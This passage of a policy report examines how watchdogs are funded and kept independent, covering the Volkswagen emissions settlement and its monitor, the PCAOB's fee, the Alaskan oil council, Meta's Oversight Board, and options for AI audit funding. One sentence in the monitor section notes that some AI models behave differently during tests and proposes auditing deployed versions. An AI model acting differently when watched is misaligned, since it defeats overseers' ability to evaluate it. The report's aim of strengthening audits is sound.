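Outside California, Volkswagen is "solely responsible for every aspect of selecting" the investments. The EPA reviews each plan only to check that it is consistent with the decree. It has to give specific consent only for programs such as car sharing. Volkswagen has to invite suggestions from states, cities and tribes, but it doesn't have to act on them or even reply. If Volkswagen plans 50 stations along one highway and a state thinks another highway needs them more, the EPA has little ground to object as long as Volkswagen can show a reasonable need for its choice.

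The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, has a stronger power, because it may "in its discretion" refuse all or part of a plan. CARB used this power to ask for things the decree didn't guarantee, such as credit card payment and faster chargers. A California law also requires it to hold public hearings on the plans and to try to direct at least 35% of the money to low-income or disadvantaged communities.

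But CARB can't write the plan itself. Lawyers who had read the proposed settlement told von Kaenel that CARB had little leeway to direct changes and that the EPA had even less. CARB also has a reason to approve the plan, because a refusal would delay chargers that California badly wants.

Both regulators rely on an outside accounting firm to check Volkswagen's spending. Volkswagen nominates three firms and pays the one that the federal government picks after consulting CARB. This check is useful but mainly concerns money. Volkswagen must pay any shortfall in the required spending as a penalty. However, the accountants can certify every dollar even if the chargers it paid for keep breaking down. Volkswagen's yearly reports must show how much drivers use the chargers and describe maintenance problems, but the decree doesn't require a figure for how often the chargers work.

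### $600 million without performance standards

By January 2024, Electrify America had almost 4,000 chargers, including more than 1,000 in California. Only Tesla had a larger fast-charging network in the United States, according to *California Approves Final $200M Payout to EV Charging Giant*, a Sacramento Bee article republished by Government Technology.

Studies by UC Berkeley and the data firm J.D. Power found that public chargers run by companies such as Electrify America failed customers roughly 20–30% of the time. These figures cover several companies, so they can't show that Electrify America was worse than its competitors. But its chief executive, Robert Barrosa, told CARB that keeping older equipment running 90% of the time was "a struggle". He blamed much of the trouble on outside manufacturers and said repair teams now responded to broken chargers in about 24 hours instead of 48.

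CARB had approved the first three plans, worth $600 million, without performance standards. The decree did let it penalize Volkswagen for each failure to carry out an approved maintenance plan. The penalty is $2,000 a day for two weeks, $10,000 a day until day 30, and $50,000 a day after that, so a failure lasting 60 days would cost nearly $1.7 million. But a broken charger doesn't trigger the penalty by itself, so CARB has little to enforce if the maintenance plan sets no target for uptime or repairs.

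The same thing nearly happened with the last $200 million. In their *Staff Analysis of Electrify America's Cycle 4 Zero-Emission Vehicle Investment Plan* (2024), California Air Resources Board (CARB) staff recorded public requests for more reliable stations but recommended approving the plan. Several board members had their own frustrations with Electrify America's chargers, and the chair, Liane Randolph, had reported a fault that went unaddressed for days. The board approved the plan unanimously on January 25 but told the company to work with CARB staff on standards for uptime, performance and repair times.

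CARB approved the improved maintenance plan in October 2024, nine months after it had approved the money. It would have had more bargaining power if it had approved the maintenance plan first. There is no fifth spending plan for it to refuse, so its main remaining threat is the daily fines. Carleen Cullen, an advocate for electric cars, urged CARB to use them if the company falls short.

The final plan also includes $80 million for upgrades, maintenance and some electricity costs at older stations. Electrify America identified 600 chargers from its first two cycles as candidates for upgrades, which could be more than half of all those it had built in California. The new chargers are faster, so the spending is partly an improvement, but it also replaces equipment that settlement money bought only a few years earlier.

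### The competitors' complaints

Electrify America had to spend about $500 million nationwide every 30 months. ChargePoint, one of the largest charging companies, had raised $532 million in its first decade. ChargePoint told the court in 2016 that Volkswagen could "drown out" competitors because Volkswagen didn't face the usual financial limits.

Some of this seems to have happened. EVgo, another competitor, told CARB that Electrify America paid so much rent for parking spaces that grocery stores began to expect hundreds of dollars per charger each month from every charging company. It also complained that Electrify America built near existing stations. Electrify America built a station at an outlet mall in Livermore, California, that already had two EVgo sites and one Tesla site. The head of Blink, a smaller company, alleged that Electrify America had removed Blink's chargers and installed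 its own. Electrify America denied this.

These companies would have complained about any large new competitor, and drivers can benefit from competition. Higher rents are better evidence of harm, because they raise the cost of every new charger. But Ferris gives only EVgo's account of the higher rents, not figures for the whole market.

Electrify America collects data on every make of car that uses its chargers, and General Motors asked CARB to make sure that none of it reached Volkswagen. Electrify America promised not to share the data. Its first partnership with a carmaker was with Audi, whose customers received 1,000 kilowatt-hours of free charging. Although Volkswagen owned both companies, Electrify America described the negotiations as its hardest ever.

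### The trust

Volkswagen has no say in how the trust spends its money. The trustee, Wilmington Trust, manages the fund. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Volkswagen Settlement Funding* (2016), each state, tribe and territory has one beneficiary, and the money goes on to recipients such as city programs, state agencies and utilities. The decree limits these recipients to certain kinds of projects, mostly scrapping and replacing old trucks, buses and other heavy equipment.

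In the latest official figures, from the California Air Resources Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), California's share of the trust is about $423 million. By the end of 2024 the trust had paid out $351.7 million of that, or 83%, including administrative costs. CARB's plan divides the state's share like this:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Zero-emission transit, school and shuttle buses | $130 million |
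| Zero-emission heavy trucks | $79.6 million |
| Freight and marine engines that still burn fuel | $70.4 million |
| Zero-emission freight and marine equipment | $70 million |
| Charging and fueling for cars | $10 million |
| Reserve | $63 million |

The $70.4 million for engines that burn fuel can still serve the trust's purpose of offsetting the extra nitrogen oxides from Volkswagen's cars, since a newer engine emits less than the one it replaces. The decree even allows states to replace an old diesel with a new one. Environmentalists might object to this spending because electric motors would eliminate the exhaust altogether.

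Supplanting is harder to rule out, because some school districts would have replaced their old buses anyway. The amount paid out doesn't show how often this happens or how many old engines are already off the road. California's record also can't be used to judge the whole trust, because other states make their own plans.

The trustee protects the money from Volkswagen, but it doesn't pick the states' projects. California's government had to choose good ones itself, and it had no reason to favor Volkswagen's products.

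### Was Volkswagen the right company to build the network?

Electrify America's defenders point to its speed, its expertise and the network it would leave behind. Mary Nichols, who chaired CARB when it uncovered the fraud, told Ferris that the company had acted in good faith, had spent more on public chargers than anyone before it, and deserved "our thanks and our support".

The company did start quickly. Within about 18 months, it had hired a staff, commissioned faster chargers than any on the market, and signed contracts with Walmart and large property owners. But the decree's deadlines may explain much of this speed, and an independent body could have been given the same ones. The trust doesn't look slow by comparison. By the end of 2024, Electrify America was eight years into a ten-year schedule, so it should have spent about 80% of its California money. The trust had paid out 83% of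 its California money by then. Replacing buses is probably easier than finding sites for chargers, so this comparison shows only that an independent trustee need not cause long delays.

The argument from expertise is weaker. Volkswagen had little experience of public charging, and Electrify America hired people from BMW, Toyota, other charging companies and the US Department of Energy. An independent organization with $2 billion could have hired many of the same people.

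The decree does not guarantee a lasting network either. Volkswagen must maintain the chargers for at least ten years, but that period began when the decree took effect in late 2016, not when each charger was installed. A charger built in 2025 would therefore have less than two years of guaranteed maintenance unless a later plan promised more. The fourth and last investment cycle ends on December 31, 2026. After that, the network's future depends largely on whether Volkswagen still finds it worth running. It probably will while it sells electric cars, but its commercial interest is strongest where its own customers drive.

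In an earlier settlement, in 2012, California made the energy company NRG put $100 million into a charging business as a penalty for its role in the 2001 energy crisis. NRG later spun off the business, which became the independent company EVgo. A settlement could use an offender's money and speed to start a network, then require the offender to give it up by a fixed date.

An AI company ordered to pay for safety research could make the same case for running its own institute. It could start quickly and give the researchers access to its models. But it would choose the institute's leaders and research topics. Like Volkswagen, it could also meet a spending target with work that mostly helped its own products. If regulators agreed, they would need to set standards for the results before approving the first payment.

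### How Volkswagen got its monitor

The monitor is the closest of the three to an AI company's auditor. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen proposed three candidates and could say which it preferred. The department chose "in [its] sole discretion" and could ask for three more names if it disliked the first three. It picked Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general. Thompson also served as the independent auditor under the civil decree, and Volkswagen paid him for that role on terms it negotiated with him directly. The department could ask to see the contract.

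This is stricter than the White House accord, which lets each AI company choose its own auditor. But the right to nominate still gives a company influence over the choice. Suppose 20 firms are qualified and the company knows which three are the most lenient. If it nominates those three, the government can pick the strictest of them but can't consider the 17 stricter firms. The government can reject all three, but every new round takes time. The process for choosing the opioid distributors' monitor was better because both sides proposed candidates.

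Once Thompson was in place, Volkswagen could do little to reward or punish Thompson. The term was three years, and only the department could end it early or extend it by up to a year. Volkswagen couldn't employ Thompson or Thompson's firm for two years after the term, or discuss a job during it. These rules bring the value of the client's future business close to zero in the formula for when a false clean report pays. If anything, a harsh report could have led to an extension and more fees. But the rules don't cover other companies. A lawyer who hopes to monitor the next offender may want a reputation for being reasonable, since that offender will propose the candidates.

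Thompson's access was broad but indirect. Volkswagen had to provide the documents he asked for and help arrange interviews, and he could report any obstruction to the department. But a Volkswagen office first collected and reviewed each document to protect confidential and legally privileged information, as Failla (2021) recounts in *The New York Times Company v. United States Department of Justice*.

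Volkswagen also had to hire an outside emissions tester for three model years. The tester took cars at random from normal production and drove them on public roads, using methods it had chosen independently and recorded in advance. Volkswagen could keep business secrets out of the published reports, but it could not claim that test methods or results were secret. The tester sampled only two Volkswagen or Audi cars and one Porsche per model year. Still, these rules are sensible for a product that behaves differently during tests, as some AI models do. An AI auditor could likewise test the version that customers use, under ordinary conditions, and insist that the company not withhold test results as proprietary.

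### What the public could read

Thompson wrote two sets of reports. The yearly audits under the civil decree were public. Volkswagen had 30 days to comment on a draft, but Thompson decided whether to change anything, and Volkswagen had to post the final version within 21 days. The reports under the criminal plea agreement were confidential. The first had 129 pages of findings and 32 recommendations, which Volkswagen generally had to adopt.

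The third and last public audit, in June 2020, found no new violations, according to Volkswagen. When the monitorship ended that September, Thompson called Volkswagen "a different and better company" in a statement published by Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm that had worked on the monitorship. Volkswagen may have improved, but a clean report alone can't show that, and both accounts come from organizations that benefit from calling the monitorship a success. The confidential reports would be better evidence of how strict Thompson was.

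The New York Times asked for the monitor's reports in December 2018. The Justice Department argued that publishing a report during the monitorship would make Volkswagen's employees less candid. That is a good reason for a delay, but a much weaker one once the monitor has left. The department then released a heavily redacted copy of the first report. In June 2022, the judge ordered it to produce the report in line with the court's opinion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The New York Times Co. v. DOJ* (2022). The newspaper appealed and lost in March 2024, nearly six years after Thompson delivered the report.

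## Do compulsory fees, contracts and trusts protect a watchdog better than a settlement?

A settlement usually makes a company pay for a limited time. The Truth Initiative survived the end of most of its tobacco payments only because it had saved about half of the money. Other watchdogs get industry money in different ways. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, collects a fee that those companies must pay by law. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council monitors oil shipping in Alaska under a contract with the pipeline's operator. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust.

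The compulsory fee protects the PCAOB from audit firms, but the government can still cut its budget, replace its board or abolish it. The Alaskan council is better protected because a federal law backs its contract. The trust stops Meta from taking back what it has already given, but Meta can refuse to give more.

| | PCAOB | Prince William Sound council | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the budget? | The PCAOB, with the approval of a federal agency | The council and the pipeline operator, under a federal law | The trustees, using whatever Meta has given |
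| Who appoints the leaders? | The same federal agency | Local towns, Alaska Native groups and other organizations | Meta chose the first leaders and trustees |
| Who chooses the subjects? | The PCAOB, within its legal duties | The council, within the field of oil shipping and storage | The board, within limits set by Meta |
| Who grants access? | The law | The contract | Meta |
| Who decides what to publish? | The PCAOB, but the law keeps some criticism private | The council | The board |

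### How the PCAOB's fee works

Congress set up the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the phone company WorldCom. Under the U.S. Code, it is a nonprofit corporation rather than a government agency, and only an act of Congress can dissolve it. It writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them.

The PCAOB inspects auditors, but public companies still choose and pay them. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, its inspections raise the chance that somebody catches a false clean report.

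Audit firms pay the PCAOB registration and annual fees, but most of its money comes from the companies they audit, as PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains. Brokers and dealers pay a smaller share. The law divides the companies' share by size:

company's fee = total due from all companies × company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies

In 2026 the companies together owe $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). A company with 1% of the total market value would therefore pay about $2.8 million, even if the PCAOB had just published a damning report on its auditor.

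The PCAOB can't keep the fines it imposes either. The U.S. Code reserves them for scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB has no financial reason to find violations that aren't there.

Several other rules limit the audit firms' influence. Exactly two of the five board members must be accountants, and an accountant can be chair only if they hadn't practiced for at least five years before joining. Members work full-time and can't take money from an audit firm, except for fixed retirement payments. The PCAOB also has secure access to the firms, because a firm must register with it to legally audit public companies and can lose that registration if it refuses to cooperate.

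The PCAOB has used this protection. It found that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had signed off without enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB tends to inspect riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the finding was still embarrassing for the firms.

It has less control over publication. If inspectors criticize a firm's internal quality controls, the law keeps that part of the report private as long as the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors don't learn about a problem while it exists.

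The fee also can't stop audit firms from hiring the PCAOB's staff. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, recruited people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. A firm that knows which audits will be inspected can tidy the files beforehand, making inspectors less likely to find problems even when the PCAOB's budget is secure.

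### The government's control over the PCAOB

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American stock markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, fee and rules. Congress originally let the SEC dismiss members only for good cause, but in 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The SEC can now dismiss a member without giving a reason. In 2025, Oklahoma's legislators tried to give officials the same power over the directors of the state's tobacco trust, but the state's supreme court stopped them.

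The SEC has used its power under both parties. It removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, in 2021, when Democrats controlled the agency. The next chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new Republican leadership. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator* links to a February 2026 report that the SEC had appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair, along with three other new members. Logothetis worked for 40 years at Ernst & Young, another of the four largest audit firms, and retired in 2019, early enough to satisfy the five-year rule. The SEC had replaced most of the board at once, the kind of turnover that Oklahoma's staggered seven-year terms were meant to prevent.

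The SEC can use the budget process to influence the PCAOB without a public fight, because the PCAOB learns what the SEC wants before it votes in public. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the steps. In March 2025 the PCAOB told the SEC about its plans for 2026, and the SEC replied with guidance. The PCAOB then sent a preliminary budget, and the SEC responded in November with a "passback" letter. The PCAOB adopted its budget in December, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026.

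The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4%, from the $399.7 million that the SEC (2024) approved for 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026. The support fee fell by 18.4% to $306.0 million. The chair's pay fell by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' pay fell by 42%. The board had proposed a 20% pay cut, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for this kind of control, because companies can't refuse to pay the fee and somebody has to stop the PCAOB from charging whatever it likes. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, who compared the fee to a tax and called the SEC's oversight "a crucial check". The PCAOB chair's old salary, roughly $670,000, was also several times what Atkins earns. But an agency that controls the budget, appointments and dismissals can do more than prevent waste. *Statement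 On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) calls the cuts an "initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission", so the SEC was using the budget to change what the PCAOB does.

The law also says that the fee isn't public money, but the White House budget office decided that the automatic federal budget cuts known as sequestration apply to it. In 2026 the cuts hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7% of the PCAOB's budget. Money held back becomes available the following year, as $22.8 million from 2025 did in 2026, so the PCAOB loses little as long as this continues. Still, a law that defines a watchdog's money as private doesn't guarantee that the government can't withhold it.

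### Is the PCAOB captured?

Some of the new board's decisions are likely to please audit firms. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed to cancel parts of its 2024 rules on quality control, including a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks.

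This isn't enough to show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the SEC's preference for lighter regulation could explain these decisions without any lobbying by audit firms. The rules may also have cost more than they were worth. But an industry that can't influence a watchdog through its funding may still influence it through the officials who appoint its leaders, and a compulsory fee doesn't protect against that.

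### Three attempts to abolish or absorb it

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to give the PCAOB's work to the SEC, as Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration, had recommended. The House included the transfer in a large tax and spending bill, which it passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The SEC would have taken over within a year and lost the right to collect the support fee.

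*PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* (Flook, 2025) reports that the SEC set aside up to $100 million for the work, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget. A harsher Senate draft would also have barred the SEC from using its income from fees on stock trades to pay for the extra staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025). In a clear case of lapse, inspections of audit firms could have continued in law while losing most of their funding.

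The plan failed because of the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires 60 votes, rather than a simple majority, for provisions in this kind of bill that aren't mainly about the budget. On June 19, 2025, the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, decided that the plan needed 60 votes, and the Senate dropped it. The PCAOB's own legal protections played no part in its survival. It might have closed if Republicans had held 60 seats or if the plan had been easier to present as a budget measure.

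The next attempt, H.R. 9329, was an ordinary bill introduced in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section* summary from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Ann Wagner, the PCAOB would close two years after the bill became law. An office inside the SEC, run by the SEC's chief accountant, would take over. Companies would go on paying the fee, but the SEC would set the office's budget directly.

Keeping the fee makes this plan much better than the one from 2025, because it would still pay for the inspectors' work. Merging the two bodies might also save money, but it would reduce independence because no separate board could object in public. The bill would remove the board's seats, budget and two-term limit, and the new director would report to the agency that now supervises the board from outside.

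A House committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 23 on June 30. It has waited for a vote of the full House since September 3, according to FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026). It will probably fail. Rosenberg (2026), in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, reports that Republicans lost both chambers in the November elections and have struggled to get enough members to turn up for votes. The bill dies if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, and Republicans would then have to reintroduce it without a majority in either chamber.

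The third approach, shrinking the PCAOB and replacing its leaders, needs no vote in Congress and has worked. In November 2026 the new board approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The budget, which the SEC still has to approve, would be 12% smaller than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The board says it will modernize its inspections to find bad audits faster, so a smaller budget may not make inspections worse, but it is too early to judge.

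### The Prince William Sound council

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, owned by a group of oil companies, runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the Valdez terminal that the oil had passed through. Local people formed a citizens' council later that year, and Alyeska signed a contract in 1990 to fund it.

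The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. It guarantees the council's independence and gives Alyeska no control over its operations. It also gives the council the same access to the terminal as state and federal regulators. METR, by comparison, works inside Anthropic because the company has agreed to let it in.

Funding began at $2 million a year, and the two sides renegotiate it every three years. On its own, this would be a serious weakness, because Alyeska could respond to a harsh report by pushing for less money at the next negotiation. The federal Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes that much harder.

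The law works by setting a default that applies if there is no suitable contract:

1. The owners of the terminal and tankers must fund a citizens' council for Prince William Sound. They owe up to $2 million a year, adjusted for inflation.
2. The government's approval of their plans for handling oil spills remains valid only while they pay. They need those plans to operate.
3. Alyeska can avoid the default by funding a voluntary group instead, but only under a contract that lasts for the life of the pipeline and pays the amount in the law.
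4. The president must certify every year that the group serves the law's goals and broadly represents local communities. The Coast Guard does this on the president's behalf.

Alyeska would therefore gain little by breaking the contract, because the default would apply again and the owners would have to pay for another council or risk losing approval for their spill plans. The inflation adjustment also keeps the council's funding from losing value over time, as a fixed payment would.

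Alyeska has no vote on the council's board. The members are representatives picked by about 18 organizations, including towns and boroughs that the spill affected, Alaska Native groups, commercial fishers, fish hatcheries, tourism businesses and environmentalists. These people would suffer from another spill, so they have a personal reason to look for problems. Some have less reason than others to be hostile to Alyeska, though. Valdez, for example, gets much of its tax revenue from the oil industry.

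The council published its most damaging recent report in April 2023. Heavy snow had damaged vents on the terminal's oil storage tanks the year before, and workers had taken safety concerns to the council, which hired Billie Garde, a lawyer who specializes in workplace safety and whistleblowers. Garde concluded that the terminal posed an unacceptable safety risk to its workers and possibly to the town. She described maintenance cuts and employees who were afraid to speak up, and she called for outside audits.

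Such a report could lead regulators to order expensive repairs, so it counts as a costly finding. Alyeska continued to fund the council afterwards. Garde relied heavily on interviews with worried employees, who may not be typical. This could make the report less accurate, but it doesn't affect the council's independence.

The council can't order Alyeska to do anything. It can only advise, publish and try to persuade regulators. This limit may help to explain why the oil companies have tolerated the council for more than three decades. The annual certification is the main opening for political pressure. A hostile administration could refuse to certify the council, but the law would then require the owners to fund a replacement, so refusing wouldn't save the industry any money.

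Congress wrote these rules in 1990, while the spill was still fresh in people's minds. Alyeska had a strong reason to accept them because it couldn't move its pipeline to another state. A contract without such a law behind it would protect a watchdog much less.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in 2019 and put $130 million into a trust that December. It expected the money to last about six years. It added $150 million in July 2022, bringing the total to the $280 million that Wallsten reports. The trustees can spend the money only on the board.

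The trust is too small to be a permanent endowment. Meta's first estimate implied costs of almost $22 million a year. At a spending rate of 4%, an endowment would need about $540 million to cover that forever, while $280 million would provide only $11.2 million a year. The board therefore has to spend the trust's capital and eventually ask Meta for more. In 2024 the board planned to lay off some of its staff.

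Meta also chose the board's first four co-chairs, picked the other early members with them, and appointed the first trustees. Since then, the board has proposed its own new members. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for deciding a case against Meta.

The tightest limit on the board is that it can rule only on particular posts. At first it could consider only posts that Meta had removed, but in 2021 Meta let it consider posts left up as well. It cannot order changes to the algorithms that determine which posts people see, or to how Meta makes money from advertising. Meta has to obey a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's broader recommendations as long as it responds publicly.

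Within those limits, the board has often ruled against Meta. It overturned four of the five decisions in its first set of rulings, in January 2021. That May it agreed with Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but said an indefinite suspension had no basis in Facebook's rules. In December 2022 it criticized Meta's "cross-check" program, which gave famous users' posts extra review before Meta removed them, for serving the company's business interests.

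Meta made its second payment after the Trump ruling, so it didn't punish the board for that decision. But Meta loses almost nothing by complying with most of the board's rulings, such as an order to restore one person's post. These rulings are weaker evidence of independence than the report on the Valdez terminal, which called for changes to its funder's main operation.

In June 2023 the board ruled that Meta must take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence. It also recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months. Meta complied with the ruling but rejected the recommendation.

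The board also depends on Meta for information. Even if a trust pays for investigators, it can't make the company answer their questions. In the Trump case, Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether the platform's design had amplified Trump's posts. The board later complained that Facebook hadn't told it enough about cross-check. The board learned more after a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the press.

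In January 2025, without consulting the board, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticized Meta for making the changes hastily and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. The freedom to criticize Meta has some value, but the board had no power over the largest change to Meta's content rules since the board was created.

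The trust protects the board better than a yearly grant would. Meta can't respond to a ruling by cutting the next year's budget, and a few years of guaranteed money give members time to build a reputation that would make closing the board embarrassing for Meta. The Truth Initiative had the same advantage on a larger scale, and none of its directors owed their seats to a tobacco company.

Public companies can't stop funding the PCAOB unless they persuade Congress to change the law. Alyeska's owners would also have to persuade Congress, or risk losing their permission to ship oil. Meta can end its funding by letting the trust run out of money.

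## How could AI companies be made to pay?

AI companies could pay for outside scrutiny through a common fund, a levy, their insurers, a lawsuit or a gift.

| Route | Who has to act? | How much could it raise? | What hold would the companies keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool | The companies | $50 million for every $100 billion of AI spending, at the proposed rate | They can stop paying |
| Levy | Congress, a state legislature or the EU | The same at that rate, but from every company covered | They can lobby for a lower rate |
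| Insurance | Insurers, and governments that require cover | Unknown, but limited by what insurers stand to lose | They can choose a lenient insurer |
| Lawsuit | An attorney general or another plaintiff, then a court | Hundreds of millions of dollars, though perhaps little for oversight | They negotiate the terms of a settlement |
| Gift | A company or its foundation | Whatever the donor likes | They can refuse to give again |

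### A voluntary pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company couldn't punish a strict assessor by hiring a different one.

Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 the top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is about what a large American public company pays for its financial audit.

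AI spending has grown since then, and the contributions would grow with it. A company that spends $200 billion would owe $100 million. An industry that spends $600 billion would provide $300 million a year, slightly more than public companies pay the PCAOB. But the companies would argue over which spending counts. If only a fifth of that $600 billion went to general-purpose AI, the fund would get $60 million. The formula also favors developers that rent their computing power, because rent is usually an operating cost rather than capital spending.

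The rate is low compared with what Anthropic already plans to spend. Its share of an evaluation program with Accenture is about $200 million a year if spread evenly, which equals 0.05% of $400 billion.

A smaller fund, the AI Safety Fund, already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, started it in 2023 with a little over $10 million from companies and philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran it at first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the forum expand it to provide the initial money for the fund they propose. The AI Safety Fund shows that rivals can share a fund, but it makes research grants, which is easier than sending strict assessors into the companies that pay for it.

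Koivula and Tlaie take TÜV, the German inspection organization, as their model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. They had a good reason to pay, because a bad boiler could destroy its owner's business. AI developers have less reason to pay, since the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt other people.

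The plan also calls for rotating assessors who work with a single company, giving them a protected way to report interference, and sanctioning companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund has few sanctions, though. It could expel a company, but a company that resents its assessors may be happy to leave and save the money.

### Is it legal for competitors to share a fund?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies reached the agreement mostly in public on September 12, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown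 and the heads of the other companies agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to the "shortcut" of doing it together. They also cite a statement that senior employees of several labs signed in July, so the founders of a pooled fund should expect rivals' customers to study anything the founders say about the fund.

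Paying jointly for audits is much easier to defend than slowing down jointly, because each company can still release what it likes. But a fund could restrain trade if its members promised not to release a model without the assessors' approval, agreed to hold down assessors' fees, learned each other's release dates through the assessors, or set entry requirements that only large companies can afford. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help with such concerns. It would also help if assessors kept each company's plans secret from the others and every company decided on its own releases.

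In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, similarly argues that several existing routes already allow collective safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight.

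A new antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Senators tried to add one for AI to a defense bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or keeping competitors out, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These critics objected to a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so their arguments apply much less to a fund that only pays for audits.

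### A levy

A levy largely avoids the antitrust problem because the companies would pay under a law rather than an agreement with one another. Even the subscribers who sued don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

Brundage and colleagues list levies among the alternatives to having audited companies pay their own auditors. Regulators could also run a funding pool, or the money could come from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. A hospital that relies on an AI model has good reason to want a strict audit of it, but each hospital would rather let the others pay.

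They think even a small levy could support a large expansion of AI auditing. But they don't recommend any payment model yet, because there is little evidence on which works best. This caution is reasonable, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more honestly when a central pool pays them and somebody checks their work.

They do recommend creating an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, a nonprofit that could hold AI auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. A levy could fund this body, but the AI companies might still choose and pay their own auditors, as public companies do. In the formula for when a false clean report is profitable, the new body would raise p, the chance that someone catches the auditor, but it wouldn't lower Δ, the extra risk of losing a client after an unfavorable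 report. To lower Δ, the levy would have to pay the auditors too, and someone other than the company would have to assign them.

Neither Congress nor any state legislature appears to be considering a bill for a levy to fund outside AI audits, and the EU doesn't appear to have proposed such a levy. President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September, shortly before signing the voluntary White House accord. A state could try to charge every large developer that serves its residents, but the companies would probably challenge this in court.

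### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so Brundage and colleagues consider insurers "natural principals" for auditors, meaning the right parties to hire them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer much lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible outside assessments. This would give the companies a financial reason to want frequent and thorough assessments.

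Having insurers pay for audits works best for losses that they can afford to cover. Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. An audit that halved the chance would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of harm a year but save the insurer only $5 million. If the audit cost $20 million, the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

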